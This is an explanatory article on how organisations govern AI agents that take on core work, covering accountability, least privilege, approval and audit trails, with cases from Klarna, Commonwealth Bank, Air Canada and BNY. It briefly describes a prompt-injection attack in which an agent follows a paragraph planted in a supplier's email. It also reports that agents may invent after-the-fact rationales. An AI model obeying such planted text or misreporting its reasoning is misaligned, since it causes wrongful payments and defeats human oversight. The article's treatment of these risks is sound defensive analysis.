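# How organisations govern AI agents that run core functions

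## What it means for AI agents to run part of an organisation

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans its own steps and uses tools to carry them out. It can send a payment or change a record, for example, without a person directing each step. Companies and governments now give agents work that staff used to do, such as answering customers, changing live software, reconciling payments and following up with patients. Organisations designed their controls (signatures, spending limits, the rule that nobody approves their own expenses) for people, and these controls work poorly for agents.

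Scholars define agents in similar ways. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes systems that plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying things online. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) places systems that only help a person decide, or that produce an output without acting on it, at the other end of the scale. A program that ranks patients by urgency for a nurse is a decision aid, but it becomes an agent if it also rings the patients and books their appointments. There is no sharp border between the two, and *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats the difference as one of degree. It describes a system as more "agentic" if it pursues harder goals, works in messier surroundings, copes better with the unexpected and needs less supervision.

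An operating model is how an organisation divides work, decisions, authority and checks among its people, suppliers and systems. *Redesigning Operating Models for Agentic AI at Scale*, by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, lists six parts of the operating model that agents change, from how work is designed to how performance is measured. The most important here is decision rights, meaning who decides what. An accounts department shows how agents change those rights.

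### One invoice, handled three ways

Suppose a furniture maker orders 500 hinges at £2 each. The supplier's invoice bills for all 500, but the warehouse counted 480.

In a department run by staff, the work of paying the invoice is deliberately split among several people. A buyer has already issued a purchase order, which in effect approved the spending. The payables clerk then does a three-way match, which AccountingTools' *Accounts payable controls* describes as checking the invoice against the purchase order and the proof of receipt before authorising payment. Here the match fails because the quantities differ by 20 hinges. The clerk rings the warehouse, then the supplier, and gets a credit note for £40. A manager with authority to spend approves the remaining £960, and somebody else sends the money.

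Auditors expect different people to handle these steps. The Washington State Auditor's Office, in *Vendor payments* (2023), asks whether the people who order and receive goods are different from those who process invoices and keep the ledger. AGA, an American association of government accountants, wants spending authority to be in writing and whoever prepares a cheque neither to sign it nor to reconcile the account. Dividing the work this way means that a clerk needs an accomplice to commit fraud and that a colleague may notice the clerk's mistakes.

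If the clerk has an AI assistant, it pulls the figures out of the PDF, proposes an account for the cost, flags the missing hinges and drafts an email to the supplier. The clerk reads and corrects the work, then sends the email. According to the consultancy Bain, most corporate AI worked like this until recently. It drafted, summarised and analysed, then handed the work back to a person. Formally, every decision stays with the person who made it before, but a clerk who has accepted the suggested account four hundred times in a row has probably stopped really deciding.

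An agent may handle the invoice without a clerk ever seeing it. The agent monitors the mailbox, finds the order and the delivery note, detects the shortfall, writes to the supplier, waits two days for the credit note, books the cost and pays £960. It can do this because the finance director has authorised it to pay known suppliers up to £5,000 when the documents match.

| Decision | Staff | Staff with an assistant | Agents |
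|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a supplier the firm deals with? | Clerk | Clerk | Agent for suppliers on file, a person for new ones |
| Which account bears the cost? | Clerk | Clerk, from a suggestion | Agent |
| What to do about the 20 missing hinges? | Clerk | Clerk, with a drafted email | Agent, within a tolerance that people set |
| Does the payment go out? | Manager | Manager | Agent up to £5,000, manager above that |
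| What are the limits? | Finance director | Finance director | Finance director |

Some of this automation is old. The University of Toledo's internal auditors, for example, ask whether computer routines match invoices to orders and receiving reports. Such a routine applies a fixed rule, and a person takes over when the rule fails. The agent instead chooses how to deal with the 20 hinges itself, a decision that used to depend on a clerk's judgement.

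Microsoft's Payables Agent, which it sells for its accounting software Business Central, stops well short of the third column. The agent monitors a mailbox for invoices and shows drafts to "agent supervisors" for review, according to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)*. Microsoft's *FAQs Payables Agent* adds that a person must approve new suppliers and unusual account assignments.

Alvarez & Marsal sort these arrangements into three tiers. In the lowest tier, AI recommends and people decide. In the middle tier, AI acts within set thresholds, while people write the rules and handle exceptions. In the highest tier, AI decides and acts, while people monitor it and remain accountable. The hinge payment belongs in the middle tier.

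If an agent paid a forged invoice, an investigator would want to know who answers for the payment, whether the agent should have been able to make it, and who could have seen it, stopped it or got the money back. These questions of accountability, permissions and oversight arise in banks, health services and small shops as well as in accounts departments.

### Accountability: who answers

Shavit and colleagues consider a comparable mishap, in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the system could have required approval, the user could have kept the agent from making purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Because each can blame the others, they want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every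 uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it.

In business, the argument over responsibility is usually between the provider, which makes or supplies the model or agent, and the deployer, which uses it. (Shavit and colleagues use "system deployer" for whoever builds and operates the product around the model, so a software vendor can also be a deployer in their sense.) For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and drew on a survey of 370 executives for Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance. They report that regulators want the deployer to be responsible, while practitioners reply that a deployer can hardly oversee every agent and every decision. Legal duties vary by jurisdiction, but this practical objection applies in all of them.

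Organisations that deploy an agent usually make a named person accountable for what it does. Alvarez & Marsal want such a sponsor for every agent, and Bain would trace each action to the person who authorised it. This is easy to write into a policy, but it is unfair if the owner has no power to halt or alter the agent and can only take the blame. The owner of the invoice agent, for example, can set its payment limit, but the provider may change the model without notice, and Bain warns that the customer inherits any weakness that comes with the change.

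### Permissions: what the agent may do

An agent has only delegated authority, which is power to act that a person or organisation gives it within stated limits, such as the finance director's £5,000 limit. The general rule for setting these limits is least privilege, which means an agent gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The invoice agent needs to read one mailbox, look up orders and delivery notes, and pay suppliers already on file. It should not be able to add suppliers, change their bank details or open the payroll.

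Many agents start with far more access than that. Elsayed and Jones found that agents in large companies usually run under the account of the employee who created them and inherit everything that employee can reach. One of their interviewees, in healthcare, said that when someone with clearance for patient records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who has none, the colleague can get at the records through the agent. Part of the remedy is agent identity, which means giving the agent its own credentials so that its actions can be told apart from those of staff. Microsoft's payables agent has its own identity, and the accounting records list each of its actions under its name.

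In accounts work, auditors rely on the buyer, the clerk and the cashier being different people. Giving one agent access to all three jobs removes that separation, however modest each permission looks alone. Splitting the work among three agents may not restore it if all three run on the same model, because a forged document that gets past one will probably get past the others. Shavit and colleagues call this correlated failure, since systems trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses. Bain outlines an attack that would exploit it, in which an agent treats a paragraph planted in a supplier's email as an instruction and follows it.

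Engineers can enforce limits on agents in several ways, but managers have to choose those limits and keep revisiting them. Alvarez & Marsal warn that without explicit design, the line between what agents should do and what they actually do "inevitably drifts", and they want each expansion of autonomy to be a documented decision. That seems right, because a pilot project that goes from drafting payments to making them can change the firm's operating model without anyone having approved it.

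### Oversight: who can see, stop and reverse it

Prior approval requires a person to agree before the agent acts. With monitoring, the agent acts by itself while people watch, review samples and can intervene.

Shavit and colleagues recommend that a person approve decisions too important to get wrong even rarely, such as a large irreversible transfer. They also warn that someone who must approve many actions has to approve each one quickly, so the check can become a "rubber stamp". At one minute each, approving 2,000 invoices a day would take more than 33 hours.

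Alvarez & Marsal concludes that firms wanting the full value of agents should not constrain them with human approvals at all, and should instead rely on rules built into the system and real-time monitoring. Its evidence is thin, consisting mostly of examples from unnamed companies, including an insurer that reportedly settles more than half its claims without a person involved. The firm also sells the kind of redesign it recommends. Monitoring has the same problem of volume as human approvals. As Bain notes, no supervisor can review thousands of actions a day, and a stop button is useless without signals that show when to press it.

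A better guide is whether a mistake can be undone. Shavit and colleagues propose that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. Correcting an invoice booked to the wrong account takes two minutes, but money transferred to a forger is probably lost. On that principle, the furniture maker would let its agent code invoices without prior approval but require a person to approve the first payment to any new bank account.

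Review after the fact needs an audit trail, a record of what an agent did, on whose authority and with what information. Microsoft's product gives customers a simple version, a timeline of the key steps taken by the agent and by people on each task. Bain asks for a more demanding record, one that nobody can tamper with, that a non-engineer can follow, and that draws on the systems the agent touched rather than on the agent's own report. The last condition matters because a model's explanations are poor evidence. Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent asked to justify itself afterwards is likely to invent a rationale, and that even the reasoning a model writes out as it works does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

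Stopping an agent takes preparation. If an organisation switches off its invoice agent, some suppliers may already have agreed credit notes with it that nobody recorded. Shavit and colleagues suggest preparing a fallback before the agent starts, and making it possible to withdraw one of its powers, such as bank access, without shutting down the rest. Bain adds that a way of stopping an agent doesn't count as a control until someone has tested it.

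If an agent stays off for a month, the organisation has to do the work itself, and after relying on the agent for a long time its staff may have lost the skill. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a lender's chatbot fails in 1% of cases and a few employees handle those, but lending halts when every chatbot fails at once. An organisation that cannot do the work without the agent has little bargaining power with its supplier. This is one route to supplier lock-in, where leaving would cost so much that the customer cannot credibly threaten to do it.

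### Where the idea came from

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems", by Shavit and colleagues, was published by OpenAI in December 2023. It said that GPT-4, then the company's leading model, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. It offered seven practices, starting with tests of whether a system suits its task and ending with the ability to shut it down. It left open how to divide responsibility between the parties, a question in which OpenAI had an interest as a seller of models. The paper is about preventing harm and says little about how a company should organise itself.

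Microsoft, which sells agents and the software to manage them, supplied much of the management vocabulary. *The 2025 Annual Work Trend Index* (2025) introduced the "Frontier Firm", in which every employee becomes an "agent boss" and managers track a "human-agent ratio". The same post promoted a new release of Microsoft's Copilot software and a store for agents. Microsoft predicted three stages, according to the trade site Petri's *Microsoft's Work Trend Index Highlights How AI Agents Are Reshaping the Future*: AI as an assistant, then agents as digital colleagues under human direction, then agents running entire business processes.

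The consultancies were moving the same way. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, reported in *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) that by November 2025 McKinsey was presenting its best-performing survey respondents as companies that redesign workflows around AI. By the following spring, "operating model" had become the standard phrase. Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026) replaced the three stages with four patterns of work. A person can write with occasional help from AI, edit its drafts, hand it whole tasks, or design a system in which many agents run in parallel and refer exceptions back. Microsoft was more cautious than the year before, saying that the goal is not to move every process to the last pattern.

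### How far adoption has gone

The broadest recent survey is *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), published by McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI. It covered 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

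That figure covers use in at least one function, and the shares for individual functions are lower. *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, in the trade publication IDM, gives McKinsey's breakdown across all respondents. IT has the highest share scaling agents, at 12%, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%. Manufacturing has the lowest, at 3%. Microsoft had reported in 2025 that 46% of business leaders said their organisations were using agents to fully automate workstreams or processes. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, but Microsoft's figure looks high beside McKinsey's.

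Profits have changed less than adoption. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), about the same as the year before. This figure covers all kinds of AI, so it cannot show how agents affect profit. Only 6% were "high performers", which attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI and call its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of that group had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. McKinsey takes this as support for redesign. It may be, but the group has only 92 respondents, who judged their own results, and a well-run company could easily redesign its workflows and profit from AI without one causing the other.

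Governments have also set targets. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2026 that it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* says that ministers' performance reviews will cover how well and how fast they adopt agentic AI.

There is less survey evidence that agents have control. *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?*, by Boileau, De Pommerol and colleagues at the consultancy Oliver Wyman, draws on a survey of 130 chief information and technology officers and 70 chief executives and board-level executives. Oliver Wyman, too, advises companies on the changes it describes. Of the technology chiefs, 84% put their productivity gains at anywhere from zero to 20%, and 70% require human approval at each step. If that holds beyond this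 sample, many of the agents that McKinsey counts as scaled work more like the clerk's assistant than like the agent that paid for the hinges.

Only 10% of the technology chiefs could describe, on request, the core governance information for every agent they have in production. This is a strict test, since a chief who can do so for 95 agents out of 100 still fails. But approval at each step is of little use if the approver cannot find out who owns the agent or what it can access. Executives seem to want better governance. In Elsayed and Jones's survey, 76.1% rated transparent audit trails critical or highly critical, and 80.2% said the same of automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks policy. Boileau and colleagues found that 27% of technology chiefs had bought or built a governance platform before their first agent existed, while 60% are now adding governance to a sizeable collection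 of agents already in use.

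## Customer service at Klarna

Klarna is a Swedish bank known for "buy now, pay later" loans, which let shoppers spread the cost of a purchase over weeks or months. It had about 118 million active customers in 26 countries at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant running on OpenAI's technology was answering most of its customer service chats. According to OpenAI, the assistant's tasks include managing refunds and returns. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told CBS News that it resolves customers' issues on its own (*Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*). That makes it an agent, though neither OpenAI nor CBS News gives a limit on the refunds it may grant.

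### The first month

FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces the results Klarna published after the assistant's first month. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's service chats, which Klarna equated to the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers rated it about as highly as they rated human staff. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers resolved their requests in under 2 minutes, down from 11.

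Klarna could count the conversations and minutes directly because a chat system logs them. The 700 is a conversion from chats into jobs, and the $40 million gain was a forecast. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for outside service suppliers that year and what it now expected to pay them. Outsourcing firms employed all of Klarna's customer service workers, and he said that Klarna now needed a little over 2,000 of these workers instead of 3,000.

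The assistant took two-thirds of the chats but did the work of only 700 people out of 3,000, or 23%. Telephone work, which the chat figures leave out, may explain part of the gap. The rest probably arose because the assistant took the short, easy chats and left the long ones to people.

### Costs, headcount and the share listing

Klarna filed its prospectus for a New York listing in March 2025 and sold its shares that September. AI was central to its pitch to investors. The Information reported that Klarna claimed in the prospectus that its AI assistant did the work of more than 800 full-time staff and saved $39 million in 2024. The savings almost exactly matched the forecast.

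The prospectus also contained annual figures, which are harder to distort. Fintech Takes, a financial technology newsletter, highlighted the costs of customer service and operations, while Banking Dive highlighted the number of employees.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service and operations costs | $287 million | $240 million | $203 million |
| Full-time employees at year end | 5,527 | 4,352 | 3,422 |

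Costs fell by $47 million in 2023, the year before the assistant launched, and by $37 million in 2024, so something other than the assistant was clearly already reducing them. The assistant could still have saved the claimed $39 million, because Klarna's business was growing and it might otherwise have spent more in 2024 than in 2023. But outsiders can check the $37 million fall, while they have to take the claimed saving on trust.

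The fall in headcount is even weaker evidence. In its prospectus, Klarna attributed the fall to a strategic decision to shrink and to its use of AI. But the service workers were never on Klarna's payroll, so the assistant cannot have reduced headcount by replacing them. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the company had stopped recruiting in October 2023 and was shrinking as people left. By February 2026, Klarna reported that its headcount was 49% lower than in late 2022, which would leave about 2,800 people. Over the same period, operating expenses had fallen by 8% and revenue had doubled.

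Klarna's claims for the assistant kept growing after the listing. On an earnings call in November 2025, Siemiatkowski said it did the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025), a trade publication. CXM gave the staff figure for the start of that year as 700, although Klarna had already claimed more than 800 in its prospectus. Because the reported staff figure varies, it is better read as a rough indication of scale than as a measurement.

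### The correction in 2025

In 2025 Siemiatkowski conceded that the company had made a mistake. He told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and had hurt the quality of service, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. The day before Klarna's shares started trading, he said that the company had "probably over indexed" on cutting costs with AI and had spent six months correcting course, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). Neither article quantifies the decline in quality. The admission is still more believable than the savings, because a chief executive has little reason to invent a fault just before his company lists.

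The return to hiring was small. Klarna told City AM (*Klarna’s AI push takes centre stage ahead of IPO*) that it was running a pilot with two new service workers, which it described as an "addition, not a rehire or reversal", and that it had never fully eliminated human support. Reuters found just over two dozen vacancies of all kinds on the company's jobs page. According to Briefly's *Klarna is reassigning engineers and marketers to customer support*, three employees said anonymously that Klarna was also telling some staff that their roles were gone and redirecting them to customer support.

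The service workers Klarna's chatbot displaced were employed by other firms, and there is no sign that Klarna brought hundreds of them back. The popular account, that Klarna replaced its service staff with a chatbot and then rehired them, is therefore mostly wrong. Klarna could change course fairly cheaply because it had kept some 2,000 outsourced workers who still knew the job. A company that had ended those contracts would have had to recruit and train people while its customers waited.

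In late 2026 the assistant remains in place. Klarna (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue rose 27% from a year earlier to $1.042 billion, and that adjusted operating income roughly tripled to $91 million. These figures don't show whether customers get better answers than they did in 2024. In November Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* announced a second assistant, separate from the service desk, which shops, books tables and handles returns for a small group of early users.

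### Handover and complaints

Klarna describes the current arrangement in its annual report. The assistant works around the clock in more than 25 markets. If it cannot resolve an issue, the customer can ask for a person in the chat or request a callback on the website. First-line service deals with simple complaints, and a specialist team takes the complex or serious ones. Klarna aims to resolve the vast majority of complaints within seven days. It aims to reply to urgent complaints within an hour and resolve them within 72 hours. A customer who is still unhappy can go to an ombudsman whom Klarna appoints in its EU markets, or to a similar adjudicator in Britain.

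Klarna assigns responsibility for complaints fairly clearly. Staff classify each complaint by cause, and senior managers review regular reports on the trends. The board of Klarna's banking subsidiary is ultimately responsible for "conduct risk", which includes harm to customers from misleading communications.

The handover is less convincing because it depends on the customer asking for a person. Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask, yet needs help more than someone who knows the answer is wrong. Klarna trains employees to notice signs of vulnerability, such as a bereavement or money trouble, and lets them write off a balance where the circumstances warrant it. A customer who mentions a death in the family to the assistant benefits from that training only if the assistant recognises the sign and passes the chat to an employee. A more reliable rule would make some handovers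 automatic, for instance when a customer comes back about the same problem, mentions hardship, or disputes more than a set sum.

Klarna surveys customers after first-line phone and chat contacts, asking whether their problem was resolved and how satisfied they were. Klarna acknowledges that it has not yet set time-bound, outcome-oriented targets for its effects on consumers, so the service has no published standard to meet.

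### How service gets faster and worse at once

Customer service can get faster while still giving many customers bad answers, as an invented example based on Klarna's published averages shows. Suppose that 90 of every 100 chats are simple and 10 are hard. Human agents take 8 minutes over a simple chat and 38 over a hard one, an average of 11 minutes. The assistant takes 1 minute over a simple chat and 10 over a hard one, which cuts the average to 1.9 minutes. If it gets half of the hard chats wrong, five customers in every 100 get a bad answer, or 115,000 a month at 2.3 million chats.

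Some of this should show up in repeat inquiries, and the 25% drop in those is the best evidence in Klarna's favour. But one month is a short test. A customer who expects a refund in three weeks has no reason to complain until the fourth week, and some people give up without writing again.

If the assistant gets the easy questions and people get the hard ones, the assistant should score higher on satisfaction, so equal scores are weaker evidence of its quality than they seem. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna's key test was whether the AI made fewer mistakes than people on average, and that the company also made sure the AI's mistakes were less severe. To check this properly, Klarna would have to compare the AI and people on the same kinds of request and report the hard cases separately.

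### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, made its mistake at an earlier step, when it estimated how much work would be left for people. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new voice bot. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) reports that these were among 90 roles due to be cut. According to *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (Cyber Daily, 2025), the bank said that its technology was automating simple queries, so the bot may not have been an agent.

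Commonwealth Bank argued that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Union members said call volumes were rising, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Managers were offering overtime and had team leaders answering the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, for refusing to be open about call volumes.

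On 21 August the bank withdrew the job cuts. It said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. It apologised and let the 45 workers choose between their old job, another post at the bank and redundancy. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that management admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months.

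Both sides may have had their facts right. If the bot takes 2,000 calls a week but customers make 3,000 more, staff have 1,000 more calls to answer even though the bot works. A call centre's staffing needs depend on how many calls still reach its staff, but the bank seems to have planned around how many the bot handled.

Even on the bank's own figure, the cut looks too large. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours. The 2,000 calls would each have to last about 51 minutes to fill that time, which is implausible for the simple queries a bot handles. At ten minutes a call, the saving comes to about nine jobs. The bank may have counted other savings, but it never defended the number in public.

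Staff on the phones knew the workload was rising before management acknowledged it, and their evidence was heard only through a union and a tribunal case. Waiting until the queue had been shorter for a few months would have cost the bank 45 salaries for that time. The layoffs of health workers in El Salvador also raise the question of whether a system has really taken over the work of the people dismissed.

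### Moffatt v. Air Canada

When an automated service misleads a customer, somebody has to bear the loss. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, which decides small claims. Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, set out the facts in the ruling.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out such claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price return flights from Vancouver to Toronto and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its representatives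 admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada's main defence was that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It never explained the basis for this argument. Rivers said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal person, which he called "a remarkable submission". News reports often present this as Air Canada's own argument. The airline also pointed to the correct page and to the terms of its tariff, but it did not produce the relevant terms.

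Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

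He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which interest and fees brought to C$812.02. (The fares and taxes that he lists actually give damages of C$670.88, so two slips of ten dollars seem to have cost Moffatt twenty.)

The ruling carries little weight as a precedent. It is not a court decision, and courts need not follow it (Business Law Today). Rivers ruled against the airline on written evidence, and the airline, represented by an employee, did not submit the contract it relied on. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of fellow legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental development of existing law on automated tools. That seems about right, since the principle that a business is responsible for what it tells its customers is old.

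The ruling shows that a deployer cannot count on escaping liability by blaming its chatbot, at least before a tribunal applying ordinary negligence law, but it leaves harder questions open. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers had no reason to consider whether a language model's unpredictability changes the standard of care. A clear warning beside the chat, or a contract term that the airline had produced in evidence, might have led to a different result. The chatbot's supplier was not a party, so the case did not settle whether a deployer can recover its loss from a provider. That depends on contracts and on newer statutes in places such as the European Union. The chatbot also only gave advice. If it had issued a refund that the airline's rules forbade, the dispute might have been over whether Air Canada could take the money back.

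## BNY's digital employees

BNY, the American bank long known as Bank of New York Mellon, manages some of its AI agents as though they were staff. Each of these "digital employees" has its own login, a defined job and a human manager. This goes further than Klarna, which expressed its assistant's output as a number of full-time staff.

BNY is a bank whose customers are mostly financial institutions. It holds $59.4 trillion in assets for them and moves $2.5 trillion in transactions a day, according to *The making of a frontier firm*, a Microsoft case study from May 2026. Microsoft supplies BNY with cloud computing and Copilot licences, so it has a reason to flatter the bank, but the study describes the agents' work in more detail than most press coverage does.

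### What the bank means by the term

In Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, explained that a digital employee can be a bundle of agents, unlike an agent built for one specific task. The bank gives the bundle a login ID and an email address so that "it can essentially operate as a human would inside the environment". According to Microsoft, by 2026 each digital employee also had an avatar, an employee number in the corporate directory and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

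BNY's *AI In the Next Phase* lists digital employees alongside two other kinds of AI, "AI solutions" and the agents that employees build for themselves on Eliza, the bank's internal AI platform. In April 2026 BNY reported about 220 AI solutions and roughly 140 digital employees, according to PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026). More than half of its 48,000 employees, or over 24,000 people, were also building agents. If those agents have no manager or login of their own, most of the agents at BNY lack the controls that apply to digital employees.

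The number of digital employees has grown quickly. In mid-2025 there were dozens, which either cleaned up code or validated payment instructions, according to Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails*. Axios put the number above 100 that October. *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*, a blog post by the research firm Forrester, gives more than 130, up from 70 less than a year earlier. In March 2026 a manager at BNY Pershing, part of the group, said there were 160, according to The Daily Upside's *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices*. The bank itself gave a lower figure, 140, a month later, so he may have counted agents that were not yet in production.

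The count is also less informative than an ordinary headcount, because BNY could double it by copying the agents it already has. BNY's chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, described each role as a persona that can exist in several copies, each placed in a particular team so that none has broad access to the bank's information, according to HR Grapevine (2025). The dozens of digital employees in 2025 were therefore copies of two designs.

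### What they do, and what a person still approves

In the 2025 version of the coding job, the agent finds a flaw, writes the patch and submits it to a manager for approval. Only the steps before the approval are autonomous, though HR Grapevine's report calls the whole process autonomous.

Payments at BNY kept arriving with missing country codes, malformed addresses or garbled routing fields, and staff had to step in thousands of times a day. The bank first tried robotic process automation, software that follows a script through each screen, but maintaining the scripts took so much effort that staff were in effect doing two jobs. In spring 2025 it built an agent and kept its task narrow, because a misrouted payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer. According to Microsoft, the agent reads a vendor's address on a cross-border payment and uses a mapping service to check, for example, whether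 "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then validates the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review.

Another digital employee handles client inquiries. If a fund manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 a.m. New York time to ask why a transfer hasn't settled, the agent judges the urgency, pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply, which waits for a human manager. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) still described this arrangement in October, relying on Microsoft's study.

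BNY's agents need a person's prior approval for code repairs, payment repairs and client replies. Between 2025 and 2026 BNY gave its agents more kinds of work, including reconciliation and anomaly detection, but a person still signs off in the jobs described publicly. BNY also added more administration around the agents, including a live dashboard of volumes, cycle times, missed transactions and approval outcomes. It is developing a "Digital Employee Agency", a formal process for deciding whether a job should go to an employee, a contractor or an agent. The process covers onboarding, scorecards and eventually "offboarding", when a better version replaces an agent.

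Microsoft reports good results. Payment validations that took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and open investigations in payments fell by nearly 80%. But neither figure is an error rate. Open investigations fall if staff close cases faster, even when just as many payments go wrong. If the 30 seconds include the human review, the reviewer has very little time to notice that York is in the wrong country. If the review is not included, the time saved is less than it appears.

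BNY could probably still do this work without the agents, because many of the people who used to repair payments by hand are still there and now look for patterns in the faulty data. It may lose that ability, because it is preparing for a workforce shaped like a diamond instead of a pyramid, with fewer people at the bottom doing repetitive processing. Those junior jobs are where future reviewers would have learned to recognise a bad payment. Dependence on a single model provider is less of a concern, because Eliza can run models from different providers.

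Goldman Sachs has described its agents in similar terms but was at an earlier stage in February 2026. Its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, told CNBC that the bank was building agents on Anthropic's Claude to account for trades and vet new clients, and compared them to a digital colleague, according to Portfolio's *AI-ügynökökkel támad a Goldman Sachs* (2026), a Hungarian report of the interview. He gave no launch date. Several thousand people worked in those areas, and Argenti thought it premature to expect layoffs, though the bank might eventually drop some outside suppliers. This work is harder than that of BNY's first payment agent. Vetting a client takes professional judgement, so a reviewer at Goldman would have more trouble telling whether the agent had got it right than a reviewer checking a country code, which is either right or wrong.

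### The case for treating agents as staff

Banks already know how to control what employees can reach. They give a new clerk a login, limit it to what the job needs, check it periodically and cancel it when the clerk leaves. An agent with an employee number can go through the same process. Credentials of its own are a real improvement on the borrowed employee account that Elsayed and Jones found to be usual. (How such credentials work is a technical matter for a later section.)

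The named manager also solves the common problem of nobody looking after an agent once its builders have moved on. El Economista's *Bancos de Wall Street aceleran uso de asistentes digitales* (2026) reports that Vince, on a podcast in 2026, described an agent called "Payment Pete" that has a login and a human manager responsible for its training, quality control and performance review. The bank can contact that manager if a client complains about Pete.

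A job description helps a manager notice when an agent exceeds its role. If Pete's job is to correct country codes and it starts changing account numbers, its manager can see that something is wrong without judging whether each change was sensible. Removing unused agents matters too, because someone could use an abandoned agent's working login to get into the bank's systems.

Engineers also give ordinary software restricted accounts, written specifications, owners and retirement dates, so most of this has nothing to do with employment. The comparison with staff mainly has a social effect. A manager who has Pete on the team alongside eight people is more likely to read its output than one who has been told that IT owns a new automated process.

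### The case against

Discipline works on people largely because they anticipate it. A payments clerk double-checks an odd address because she wants to keep her job, and perhaps because she would be ashamed to send a client's money to the wrong place. BNY can cancel an agent's login, but that prospect does not make the agent careful because it has nothing to lose. Any deterrent therefore has to act on the people around the agent.

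The label "digital employee" can easily lead people to blame the wrong person. If Payment Pete makes a mistake, the obvious person to blame is Pete's manager, who may have had no part in designing it. An agent at BNY goes through sixteen steps before it reaches production, including review boards, compliance gates and model risk evaluations, so many people have looked at it by then. Saying "Payment Pete got it wrong" leaves out all of them, along with the company that made the model. It may become even harder to tell who designed an agent, because BNY is exploring a tool that would let any employee record a workflow and have Eliza draft the instructions for a new digital worker, reducing weeks of work to about an hour.

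A hundred copies of an agent have the same weaknesses, so they are less likely to catch each other's mistakes than a hundred clerks, whose weaknesses differ. Shavit and colleagues call this problem correlated failure. Calling the copies a hundred employees suggests a diversity that doesn't exist.

Treating agents as colleagues can also distort how people interpret evidence about them. Microsoft reports that reviewers were sending back some of the payment agent's work. The agent's team concluded that the work was right and the reviewers were judging it by old habits, and responded with "coaching, recalibration, retraining", as it would with a new hire. The team may have been correct, but rejections by reviewers are one of the few signals that would reveal a real fault, and a bank that gets used to explaining them away weakens its main check on the agent.

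### One error in 3,000 payments

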